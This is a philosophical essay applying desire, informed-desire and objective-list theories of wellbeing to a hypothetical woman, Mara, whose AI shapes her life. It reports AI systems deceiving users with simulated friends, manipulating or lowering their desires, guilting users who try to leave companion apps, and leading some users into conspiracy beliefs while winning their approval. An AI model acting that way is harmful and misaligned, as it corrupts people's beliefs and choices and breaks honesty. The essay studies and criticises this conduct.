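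The economist Amartya Sen thought that adaptive preferences made happiness and desire unreliable measures of how well people are doing. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they might get. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows in India were a notably deprived group. These answers are about health rather than desires, but they show that people who have never expected much may complain very little.

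Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. Men earned more and could move on to better work, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people have come to want. But she didn't think all adaptation was bad, since children who want to fly like birds are probably better off when they give up the idea.

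Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argued that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. A woman who loses the use of her legs may stop wanting to run marathons and come to love wheelchair basketball. It would be insulting to tell her that basketball doesn't really benefit her because she took it up only after running became impossible. Bruckner judges a preference by what the person herself thinks of it on reflection.

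Dale Dorsey called adaptive preferences a red herring in a 2017 paper. He accepts that some of them are defective, but not that adaptation makes them defective. If something is wrong with Jayamma's acceptance of low pay, we should be able to identify the fault without mentioning how she came to accept it, and a preference that isn't adaptive could have the same fault.

Bruckner and Dorsey are right that adaptation alone doesn't discredit a preference, but that does little to vindicate Mara's life with lowered desires. The basketball player made the best of a real limit, whereas the AI could have helped Mara keep her friends and her boat but lowered her desires instead. Elster distinguished adaptation from manipulation, in which someone else shapes a person's desires, and Mara's case is closer to manipulation. If the AI had also lowered her standards for judging her preferences, she would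 pass Bruckner's test.

Some people who use AI now show faint signs of something similar. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults with current or former AI romantic partners. Participants said they felt better and learned social skills. They also described the relationship as a drug they couldn't quit, and said it left them less interested in romance with other people.

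This may not be a lowered desire in Mara's sense, because some participants said the AI had raised their expectations and given them the confidence to wait for someone who would treat them well. For a year or two, a person who has stopped dating because she no longer wants a partner can look much like one who has stopped because she now wants a better partner. The study is too small to show how common either reason is, and it recruited partly from online communities devoted to AI companions.

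### Wanting without liking

A much larger trial tested whether an AI can make people want its company. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and acted invested in the user, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers assigned participants to these versions at random, and also assigned them to discuss either their personal lives or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and came back about a month later.

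| Outcome | Warmer versions compared with colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

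The warmer versions of the AI lost much of their advantage in appeal, partly because users tired of them and partly because other users came to like the colder versions more. Sadness at the end of the week rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, and faster with the warmer versions. People also felt less and less understood by the AI. The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one.

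For most participants, liking the AI and wanting it rose or fell together. But 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers call decoupling. They estimate that the warmer versions produced one extra case of decoupling for every 23 people who used them, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal.

These effects are modest, and four weeks is a short time. The trial compared a warmer chatbot with a colder one, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off without either. The comparison between daily users and the single-session group is weaker still, because people were not randomly assigned to those two groups. "Wanting" also overstates what the main measure captured, which was whether people felt sad that the week's conversations had finished. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for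 good. The health results are more informative, because the intervals are narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm over the month unlikely, though a vulnerable minority could still have fared much worse than average.

A hedonist would see little effect on wellbeing in these results. The warmer versions improved people's mood more after a conversation, but the advantage shrank with use and didn't carry over into their general emotional health. On the simple desire theory, a new desire for the AI's company is good for people as long as it is satisfied, so the harm came when the trial ended and they lost access to the AI. Fehige would say that the new desire could harm them but never benefit them. A global theorist would need to know whether participants wanted to become people who miss a chatbot, which the trial didn't measure. The questions on social health covered whether people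 had friends to rely on, which matters on an objective-list theory, but using a chatbot for a few minutes a day for a month is unlikely to end a friendship.

AI companies mostly measure the desires users have early on. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises developers for training systems on ratings and comparisons that capture immediate satisfaction and miss what happens later. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually collect such ratings after a single conversation, when a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage.

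Watching what people keep choosing wouldn't fully solve this problem. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that a system can become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce, intensify, or narrow". If a user comes back every evening for a year, the AI may be good for her, or it may only have made her want to come back.

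## Informed-desire theories

A woman badly wants a slice of cherry pie but doesn't know that she has developed a severe allergy to cherries. She wants the pie for its own sake, so the simple desire theory counts eating it as good for her, although most of us would stop her. Heathwood uses a case like this to explain why so many desire theorists idealise, which means asking what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

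Ignorance can also distort a person's choice of a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of either job, so he stays. Gardening might have been better for him. Appealing to Parfit's global preferences doesn't help here, because the monk's preference is already about his whole life. Mara is in a similar position when she doesn't ask the AI for something because it has never occurred to her.

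Heathwood treats the pie like the drink from the polluted river, as good for the woman in itself but bad for her overall. He therefore doesn't have to guess whether she would still want the pie if she knew. This reply is less useful for the monk, because staying need not frustrate any of his desires. On the simple theory, the garden is better for him only if we count desires he would acquire there, and counting such desires is why the theory favours Parfit's addict.

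### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's adviser

Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The emotional part matters because a man deciding whether to have children can know every statistic about sleep and school fees and still not know how he will feel when his daughter first laughs. To judge a whole life, he would have to foresee the results of every course open to him, imagine them all properly, and see which he now wanted most. Sidgwick didn't accept the view in the end, but Rawls built on it in 1971, defining a person's good by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts.

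In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through a process similar to therapy. The person would repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference. She need not be omniscient, since Brandt meant only facts that the science and public evidence of her day support. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. Suppose a terrier bit a girl when she was four, and she still hates dogs at forty. If she keeps picturing the hundreds of dogs that have passed her without incident, the aversion may fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational.

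Brandt called the process cognitive psychotherapy. He required any change in desire to come from the facts alone, not from anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or artificially induced moods. That would exclude most of the ways a charming AI might persuade Mara. Brandt admitted that some desires from childhood might be too firmly fixed for any facts to change, and his definition counts those desires as rational. He also doubted desire theories in general. In a 1982 passage that Heathwood quotes, he says their fundamental difficulty is that desires change over time.

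In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin described an informed desire as one formed by appreciating what its object is really like. He also saw a problem with giving people whatever their informed selves would want. He would have wanted caviar if he had had an educated palate, but he didn't have one, so caviar would have been wasted on him. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that only the satisfaction of desires a person actually has can benefit her. If a theory implies that caviar is good for Griffin anyway, it is an objective-list theory that uses informed desire to find out what belongs on the list.

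Peter Railton's solution, from 1986, was to ask the informed self for advice. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids instead. The procedure has three steps:

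1. Take the person as she is, with her actual body, character and circumstances.
2. Imagine a counterpart who has complete and vivid knowledge of all this and makes no mistakes in reasoning.
3. Ask what the counterpart would want the actual person to want, supposing that she were about to find herself in that person's position.

An informed Griffin can therefore love caviar and still advise against serving it to the Griffin who would hate it.

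### What Mara's adviser would want

In the deceived version, Mara's adviser knows that the friends are simulations and that nobody has bought a boat. Because the AI left Mara's desires alone, the adviser still wants real friends, and she would want Mara to keep wanting them and to get them. The deceived life therefore ranks below the participating one and very probably below the comparison life, as it did on the simple theory. Idealising adds little here because Mara's basic desires were never mistaken, only her belief that they had come true.

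But the adviser can distinguish between having real friends and finding out about the false ones. If Mara were seventy-nine with a month to live, the adviser might prefer her never to know. If she were thirty, the adviser might want the AI to introduce some real people first, so that she had somebody to talk to when she found out about the false ones.

In the created-desire version, the adviser learns how Mara came to love the coloured lights. A desire that rested on a false belief would probably fade, but the AI made the lights strongly attractive to Mara without deceiving her, and she sees them exactly as they are. Her desire could survive complete information, as the grass-counter's could. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of that case, the counter knows all her options and still wants above all to count grass. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect information to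 remove such desires are quietly assuming that it removes desires for things that aren't worth having. If so, they are using a standard other than desire to judge what is worth having.

The adviser also knows what friendship and boatbuilding would be like for Mara, which might revive the desires that the AI removed. If so, the adviser would want Mara to want friends and boats again, and perhaps to keep the lights for winter evenings.

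The adviser's wishes are easiest to predict in the lowered-desire version. Mara stopped wanting friends and boats because friendships take years and boats leak. The adviser knows that the AI could have helped with both, and she can vividly imagine an afternoon's sailing with someone Mara has known for a decade. She would probably want Mara to want these things again. But she wouldn't want the AI to send six strangers round for supper that night, because company would be as useless to Mara in her present state as caviar was to Griffin. On the simple theory, this life looked bad when we added up satisfied desires and perfect when we took the proportion satisfied. Railton's procedure gives us a reason to think it falls short whichever way we count.

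These results depend on how deeply the AI has changed Mara, because the procedure starts from her actual character. If the AI removed her desire for friends but left her capacity to be moved by friendship, learning the facts may bring the desire back. If it removed the capacity too, an adviser who knows everything about friendship may still be indifferent to it, as someone with no ear for music may be to a string quartet described accurately. We could start from Mara at twenty instead, and that adviser would surely reject both changes. But we can't use more information to decide which age to start from.

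### Knowing what every life is like

To work out how much value Mara has lost, her adviser must compare an enormous number of lives to find the best one that was open to her. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that no single person could do this.

Sobel considered two ways the adviser might get the necessary experience. She might live the lives one after another and remember them all. But the twentieth life will feel different to someone who remembers nineteen others, and the character of some lives, such as life in a sheltered religious community, depends partly on knowing no other. Or she might forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. She would then be looking back on lives whose values she may no longer share, and it isn't clear that someone who suddenly remembered hundreds of lives would choose sensibly.

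Rosati added that a person's character affects what she can appreciate. A shy woman can't experience a crowded party the way someone who loves crowds does unless she stops being shy. If we keep changing her character to fit each life, we no longer have the single person whose preference was supposed to determine which life is best for her.

A natural reply is that the adviser rarely needs to know every life. The monk's adviser has to compare only three, and the gaps in her experience of the garden may not be large enough to change the result. For Mara, we can compare her actual life with the comparison life. This is a reasonable defence of informed desire as a way of ranking particular lives, but not as a way of finding the best one. Comparing Mara's two lives can show that she has lost at least a certain amount of value, but not how much she has lost altogether.

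David Velleman (1988) raised a different difficulty for Brandt. The same fact can be presented in many forms, such as a sentence, a photograph or a story, and these can affect a person's desires differently even when all are accurate. Brandt wanted the facts to be as vivid as possible, but that doesn't tell us which form to use. Suppose Mara's adviser watches a speeded-up film of a woman sitting on a sofa for sixty years, looking at a wall. The adviser will probably be appalled, but she may be enchanted if she sees the patterns on the wall as Mara sees them.

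One response is to show Mara both films and count a preference only if she keeps it under every fair presentation. Some pairs of lives will then have no ranking, and that may be correct. But someone still has to decide which presentations are fair, and in Mara's world the AI would probably do it.

### Whether to trust the adviser

Even if the adviser could exist, she may be so unlike Mara that her wishes don't determine what is good for Mara. Heathwood describes an adviser who finds her actual self's ignorance and poor taste pathetic and wishes her ill. An informed Griffin might think that someone should shoot him if he ever became that uncultivated again, but it doesn't follow that being shot would be good for him.

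Richard Arneson considered stipulating that the adviser's only aim is to promote the wellbeing of the person she advises. As Heathwood points out, this makes the theory circular, because what is good for Mara is then whatever someone who wants what is good for Mara would want her to have.

Railton's wording helps a little, because his adviser expects to end up in the actual person's position. Most people feel less contempt for a life once they learn they will have to live it. But contempt can persist even then, since some proud people sincerely say they would rather die than live as their neighbours do.

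Rosati later suggested that an idealised self has authority over someone only if that person, as she actually is, would accept that self as fit to judge. This keeps the theory close to Mara's own point of view, but it also means that an AI could alter whom she accepts as a judge. If it has taught her to distrust any judgment she would reach away from home, she will reject the idealised self who might have warned her.

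### Why correct desires at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles a desire theorist to make these corrections. We trust a thermometer in the shade more than one in the sun because the air has a temperature, which the shaded thermometer measures more accurately. We would have the same reason to prefer informed desires if desires detected what was already good for us. But desire theorists hold that things are good for Mara because she wants them, so there is no prior good for her desires to detect. This makes it unclear why the desires of a hypothetical, better-informed Mara should count for more than her actual ones.

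The theorist can answer that uncorrected desires give the wrong result about the pie and the monk. Enoch would reply that this shows she needs the correction, but doesn't show that her theory justifies it.

Sobel offered a better answer in 2009. When someone wants a thing, she wants it for what she takes it to be. The woman with the allergy wants a harmless pie, but the pie on the table would harm her. Once she knows this, her attitude is towards the pie as it actually is, so correcting her desire is a way of taking it seriously.

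Sobel's answer works well for false beliefs and for options that a person can't picture, so it covers the pie and the monk. It doesn't cover a desire whose object the person already sees clearly. Mara knows exactly what the lights are like, so the answer gives us no reason to correct her love of them. Someone who still thinks her love shouldn't count has to object to how she acquired it, as Sumner does when he requires a person's happiness to be autonomous as well as informed.

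### When the AI supplies the facts

On an informed-desire theory, Mara's opinion of her life is only evidence of what she would say if she were fully informed. That evidence is weaker if she could not have reached a different opinion.

Suppose we start out thinking it 50% likely that a fully informed Mara would approve of her life. If the actual Mara has heard the facts from many people, perhaps she will say yes 90% of the time when her informed self would approve, and 30% of the time when her informed self would not. When she says yes, the probability rises to:

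(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose the AI chooses which facts she hears, and in what order, so skilfully that she will say yes in either case. Both figures become 100%, and the probability stays at 50%. Her answer is then no evidence, even if she is sincere and everything the AI told her was true.

An AI need not intend this result, because one that learns from users' approval may come to produce approval in any way that works. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The paper lists Sharma and McCain under Anthropic and their two co-authors under other institutions. Anthropic thus had an interest in the results, though it also had data that few outsiders could get.

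The researchers distinguished three ways in which a conversation can go wrong for a user. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- An AI might lead her to believe that the forest is scrubland, which distorts her beliefs.
- It might pressure her into ranking the economy above wildlife when that isn't what she values.
- It might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her view, so that her action no longer fits her values.

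Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user handing her moral judgments to the AI. They also recorded signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret or a user acting on a false belief. Claude models rated the transcripts on a four-step scale, and more than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's.

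To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion, share of the 1.5 million | 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.01% to 0.076% |
| Signs that distortion had occurred, share of the 1.5 million | 0.048% | None found | 0.018% |
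| Approval where the potential was moderate or severe | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Approval where distortion appeared to have occurred | Above baseline | Well below | Well below |

Severe cases are rare, but a rate of 0.076% would still mean 76,000 a day across a hundred million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

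The last row of the table is the most relevant to Mara. People who acted on the AI's advice and later regretted it tended to give a thumbs down. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI wrote, and then felt that the words weren't theirs. But people who had adopted false beliefs were more satisfied than average. In one group of about fifty conversations, users had accepted elaborate conspiracy theories and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most still believed the theories, so they didn't know that the AI had misled them and couldn't mark it down for that.

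This contrast comes partly from the method. The researchers used regret as one of the main signs of distorted actions and values, so low approval in those cases was almost guaranteed. The method would have missed a user whose values had shifted without her noticing, so finding no such cases among the 1.5 million is weak evidence that there were none.

The approval data have other limits. Only some users rate conversations, and they may not be typical. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who want agreement may seek out conversations that distort their views and also enjoy them, so the higher approval doesn't show that distortion causes approval. The data also cover only one company's assistant, one conversation at a time.

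Whether such approval makes assistants worse depends on how developers use it. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers didn't much change how common such responses were, so this preference model apparently neither strongly rewarded the problem nor corrected it.

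### Reflective endorsement as a company standard

Anthropic uses an idea close to Railton's in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants its AI assistant, Claude, to have. The document, published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), accepts users' reliance on Claude if they "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but the case is different if the person has said she wants to improve. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

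Anthropic also asks Claude to consider a user's final goals and long-term flourishing as well as her immediate desires, without being paternalistic. Claude has to guess what she would endorse, often from a single conversation. The guess would be least reliable for someone like Mara, whose reflection an AI has already shaped. But Anthropic separately tells Claude to avoid flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation, and Claude can follow that advice whatever the user thinks of it. The company acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. The 1.5 million conversations took place before the document was published, so they can't show whether it has helped.

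OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), puts autonomy at the front. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. It also aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command, an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, because the company values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters if users are to make informed choices.

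Respecting autonomy and seeking reflective endorsement usually lead to the same behaviour, but in Mara's case they might not. Suppose she came to love the lights without being manipulated and asks for them every day. An assistant that only respected her autonomy would show them to her. One that cared about what she would endorse on reflection would also have reason to ask, at least once, whether she still wanted to build boats.

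### What would make Mara's approval count

Other people influence how everyone reflects. Mara's parents and teachers shaped what she finds worth wanting, and her friends told her much of what she knows. But these people disagreed with one another, and none of them controlled everything she heard.

Her approval would be better evidence if some of her information came from people and records the AI doesn't control, including people who think she has made a mistake. It would also help if she had seen her life presented in several ways. If she approves of it after one of the two films and is horrified after the other, neither reaction is strong evidence.

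Time away from the AI could also help, if its influence fades. An afternoon would be too short, because people often miss a habit most when they have just given it up. A few months among boatbuilders, with the lights still available whenever she wanted them, would be a fairer test.

None of this is enough if the AI can change Mara's desires directly, since she might travel for a year and come home still loving the lights. What she said before the change would then be better evidence. If the AI had explained to her at twenty exactly what it proposed to do, let her discuss it with people it didn't control, and gone ahead only if she agreed, her agreement would be good evidence of what an informed Mara wanted at that age. If her later desires also count, it would be weaker evidence of what she ought to want at forty.

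We could also compare Mara with people much like her. Suppose a thousand of them are each randomly assigned one of two AIs, one that steers people towards lights and one that steers them towards boats. If almost everyone approves of the life they end up with, their approval is mainly evidence of which AI they had. But if most of the boatbuilders try the lights and go back to their boats, while many of the others give up the lights after a summer on the water, we would have some reason to think that an informed Mara would choose the boats.

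## Objective-list theories

Objective-list theorists judge Mara's life by what it contains, so they don't have to guess what she would choose if she were informed. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) gives loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure as examples of goods on the list. On his account, these goods need not share any further feature that makes them good, and they benefit people regardless of how people react to them.

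Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, compares an objective-list theory to the Ten Commandments, which list wrong acts. A desire theory is more like the divine-command theory, which explains what makes those acts wrong. Fletcher treats hedonism as a list with one item. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If the ascetic feels some pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him, although he doesn't want it. So hedonists can't reject longer lists merely because they include things that some people don't want.

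### Three lists

John Finnis belongs to the natural-law tradition, which draws on Thomas Aquinas and holds that some things are good for human beings by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* gives Finnis's 1980 list. Griffin's list comes from *Well-Being*, and Fletcher proposed his in 2013.

| | Finnis | Griffin | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship | Friendship | Deep personal relations | Friendship |
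| Knowledge | Knowledge | Understanding | Not listed |
| Achievement | Not listed | Accomplishment | Achievement |
| Pleasure | Not listed | Enjoyment | Pleasure, happiness |
| Autonomy | Practical reasonableness | Autonomy, liberty and basic capabilities | Not listed |
| Others | Life, aesthetic appreciation, play, religion | None | Self-respect, virtue |

Griffin doesn't fit easily into this group, because he rejected objective lists as too insensitive to differences between people, as Skelton explains in *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )*, and thought of his five goods as what people would want if they were informed. But in *‘Wellbeing’, ‘welfare’, ‘utility’ and ‘quality of life’*, Griffin (1998) also pointed out an advantage of a list. He wanted people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but he didn't think their flourishing would make his own life better. A list can explain why it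 wouldn't, because their flourishing is not an instance of his friendship, knowledge or anything else on the list. For the same reason, the recovery of Parfit's stranger doesn't benefit you.

The biggest disagreement is about pleasure. Only two of the eight natural-law lists that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares include it. Some natural-law philosophers follow Aristotle in thinking that pleasure is not good apart from the activity a person enjoys. On Finnis's list, the lowered-desire Mara has little besides her life and health, and the 8 for her feelings adds nothing by itself. On Fletcher's list, she also has pleasure and probably happiness.

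*The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker 2015) gives pleasure, knowledge of important matters, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy as examples of what the theory counts as good for a person. These five cover most of what the lists above have in common, so we can use them to assess Mara's life.

### Developing human capacities

Perfectionists try to explain why these things are good. They hold that it is good for people to develop and use characteristically human capacities, much as it is good for an oak to put down deep roots. Gwen Bradford, in *Perfectionism*, says this keeps the appeal of the objective list and adds a single justification for everything on it. Knowledge, for example, develops our reason, and achievement develops our will. Thomas Hurka's 1993 book, also called *Perfectionism*, gives the fullest modern account, though he presented it as a theory of the good human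 life rather than of wellbeing.

If the AI rewired Mara's brain one night so that she woke up understanding the tides, an objective-list theorist could count this as a gain in knowledge. But a perfectionist who cares about the use of reason would see little gain until Mara used that understanding in her own thinking.

The deceived life is a harder case for perfectionists. Mara plans, reasons and perseveres inside the simulation, so if only the use of her capacities matters, little is wrong with her life. Hurka avoids this conclusion by also requiring that her beliefs be true and her aims succeed.

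Perfectionists also have trouble explaining why simple pleasure and pain matter. A warm bath is good for Mara and a toothache is bad for her, but neither has much to do with her characteristically human capacities. Objective-list theorists can add pleasure to the list. They also don't need a theory of human nature, which Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, considers an advantage. He objects that perfectionists often rely on a controversial metaphysics, propose one ideal life for everyone, and put too much weight on what is unique to humans.

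### What Mara knows

Mara has plenty of pleasure in all five versions, so on Hooker's list none of them is worthless. They differ in everything else.

In each of these lives the AI could teach Mara almost anything, but having access to knowledge is not the same as having the knowledge. The participating Mara asks about the tides and learns the answers. The passive Mara owns an excellent chart of the estuary, which the AI made, but she may never look at it. In the created-desire and lowered-desire lives, she no longer wonders about the estuary. The deceived Mara may know a good deal about tides, but she does badly if knowledge of important matters counts for most, because she is wrong about whether she has any friends.

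Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list because he suspects that including it would count the same good twice. When knowledge seems to benefit someone, he suggests, the benefit really comes from achieving what she set out to learn, or from using intellectual virtues such as curiosity and care. If he is right, the overnight rewiring does not in itself benefit Mara. But someone who learns by chance that her late father had forgiven her seems to gain something besides comfort, even though she hasn't achieved anything or shown any special care.

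### Achievement and automation

Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an achievement needs more than a process that ends in a product, since an acorn growing into an oak tree is not an achievement. On her full account, the process must also be difficult, and the person must competently cause the product. Danaher (2017), in *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements*, illustrates the last condition with a lottery. If he buys a ticket and wins, he has done something exceptionally hard, but he hasn't achieved anything because he won by luck rather than skill.

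The participating Mara meets all the conditions when she builds a boat. Cutting and fitting planks is difficult, and the boat floats because she does it well. The AI's corrections to her drawings make the job easier, so this may be a slightly smaller achievement than building the boat without help. The passive Mara asks for a boat and gets one. Her request starts the process, as Danaher's trip to the shop did, but the AI does the skilled work.

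Some cases fall in between. An architect achieves something when builders put up the house she designed. If the passive Mara had worked out the lines of the hull herself and left only the carpentry to the AI, she would have designed a boat, which can be very difficult. Merely asking for a pretty boat that doesn't leak would not count as designing one.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation creates "achievement gaps" at work. Suppose an AI reads a scan, finds a tumour and recommends the treatment, and a doctor signs the form. The patient recovers, but the doctor did too little of the difficult part for the recovery to count as her achievement. Danaher and Nyholm compare this with the better-known responsibility gap, where an automated system does harm and nobody seems to be to blame. They were writing about jobs, but in the passive version the gap covers everything Mara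 might do.

Mara might close the gap by making things difficult on purpose. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she agrees to use a club. Mara could likewise build a boat by hand, although the AI would make a better one much faster.

On Bradford's account, this restores achievement completely. She thinks the value of an achievement comes mainly from its difficulty, because difficulty exercises the will, and even a failed attempt can have some of this value. So the boat doesn't have to be needed, or even finished, for building it to have value. The deceived Mara may also achieve a little, because her work in the simulation is hard and she does it well, though it produces no boat.

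People who value achievement partly for its results will think that something is still missing. A doctor who cures a patient nobody else could have saved has done more than one who works through the same diagnosis as a puzzle when an AI could supply the answer. Self-chosen difficulty can give Mara the second doctor's kind of achievement but not the first's. Boatbuilding loses little by this, since hobbyists already build boats they could buy for less, but medicine would lose far more.

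### A friend who always obliges

Aristotle thought that friends wish each other well and that each knows the other does. Mara has friends like this in the participating life but none in the deceived one. Her friends in the passive life may wish her well, but the letters they are fond of came from the AI. This leaves open whether the AI itself could be her friend.

Many people already feel close to an AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research on chatbots built for lasting emotional relationships, including several of De Freitas's own studies. Users of one such app, Replika, felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. Users of ChatGPT, which is not built for relationships, ranked it below all the people they were asked about.

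Talking to an AI companion also relieved loneliness, about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. The main reason seems to be that people felt heard. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each day's use, but the effect did not grow. In another experiment, texting every day with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the pairs of people had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.

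These studies measure comfort and closeness, but an objective-list theorist wants to know whether there is a friendship. De Freitas notes that AI companions, unlike people, are always available and reliably uncritical. These traits help them provide comfort, but are part of the difficulty in calling them friends. If Tom walks over in the rain to help Mara turn a hull, he gives up an afternoon he could have spent otherwise. An AI that grants every request can't choose her over something else. It can tell her that the hull is ugly if she asks for honesty, but she can withdraw the request as soon as the honesty hurts.

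Friendship also depends on what happens when Mara is not there. William Lauinger gives the example of a friend who defends you when others belittle you behind your back. He thinks objective-list theorists have trouble explaining how this benefits you, since it never affects your life. Reichlin replies that you do benefit, because if your friend kept quiet, the friendship would be partly a pretence. The deceived Mara has nobody who could be loyal or disloyal to her in this way.

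Friends also need things from each other, and companion apps can imitate this. De Freitas reports that all five major platforms in an audit used emotional manipulation when people tried to end a conversation, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. He thinks these tactics work partly because people want to look after anyone who seems distressed. If the AI has no needs, Mara feels that she has helped someone when she has helped nobody. If it did have needs and feelings, she could care for it, but something that must grant her every request would be closer to a servant than a friend.

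An AI can still help people have friends. In a six-week study, students who used a wellbeing companion came to feel more connected to their university than those who didn't. The evidence is thin both for such benefits and for the claim that companions replace human friends. For the Mara who participates, her AI helps with friendship when it mentions that Tom walks his dog at seven.

### Options, choices and aims

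Autonomy can mean having options, choosing among them or forming one's own aims. Joseph Raz imagined a man who makes choices all day but has almost no options. The man is trapped in a pit with enough food to stay alive, and he can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear.

Mara, by contrast, has more options in the satisfied life than in the comparison life, where the AI refuses some requests. If autonomy depended only on options, the satisfied life would be better in all five versions.

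In the deceived life she chooses freely among options that aren't what she thinks they are. She decides to spend her birthday with an old friend, but the friend doesn't exist. In the passive life she has aims of her own and leaves the smaller choices to the AI. She loses little when it chooses between two brands of varnish, but more when it decides what to write to a friend whose marriage is ending.

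In the created-desire life, Mara can ask for blue lights, red lights or a boat, but the AI has determined her aims, and she never asks for the boat. In the lowered-desire life, she always wanted the soup and the warm room, but the AI decided which of her other aims she would keep. If she had understood the change at twenty and asked for it, as a Stoic might, wanting less would have been an aim she formed for herself.

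Griffin thought autonomy valuable for everyone but accepted that some people find it so frightening that they are better off without it. Reichlin thinks that such people may gain less from it, though many can learn to value it with support. An AI might do a nervous man's tax return for him, or talk him through it each year until he can manage alone. On Reichlin's view, the second could be better for him in the long run.

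### Bostrom's five defences

How many of the goods on an objective list could people keep in a world where nothing needs their effort? According to Matthew Hammerton's review, Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which people lose their jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which even exercise and study become unnecessary because, for example, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom offers five defences against the worry that life would then be empty: hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement. Each is for people who find the earlier ones insufficient.

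| Defence | Example | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Safe and lasting bliss | Pleasure |
| Texture of experience | Reading great novels with a great critic's understanding | Knowledge, aesthetic appreciation |
| Activity for its own sake | Walking the dog, a game of snooker | Play, and autonomy if people choose the activity |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing Everest on foot when a machine could carry you up | Achievement |
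| Social entanglement | Keeping a promise to remember your grandmother | Friendship, and religion for those who include it |

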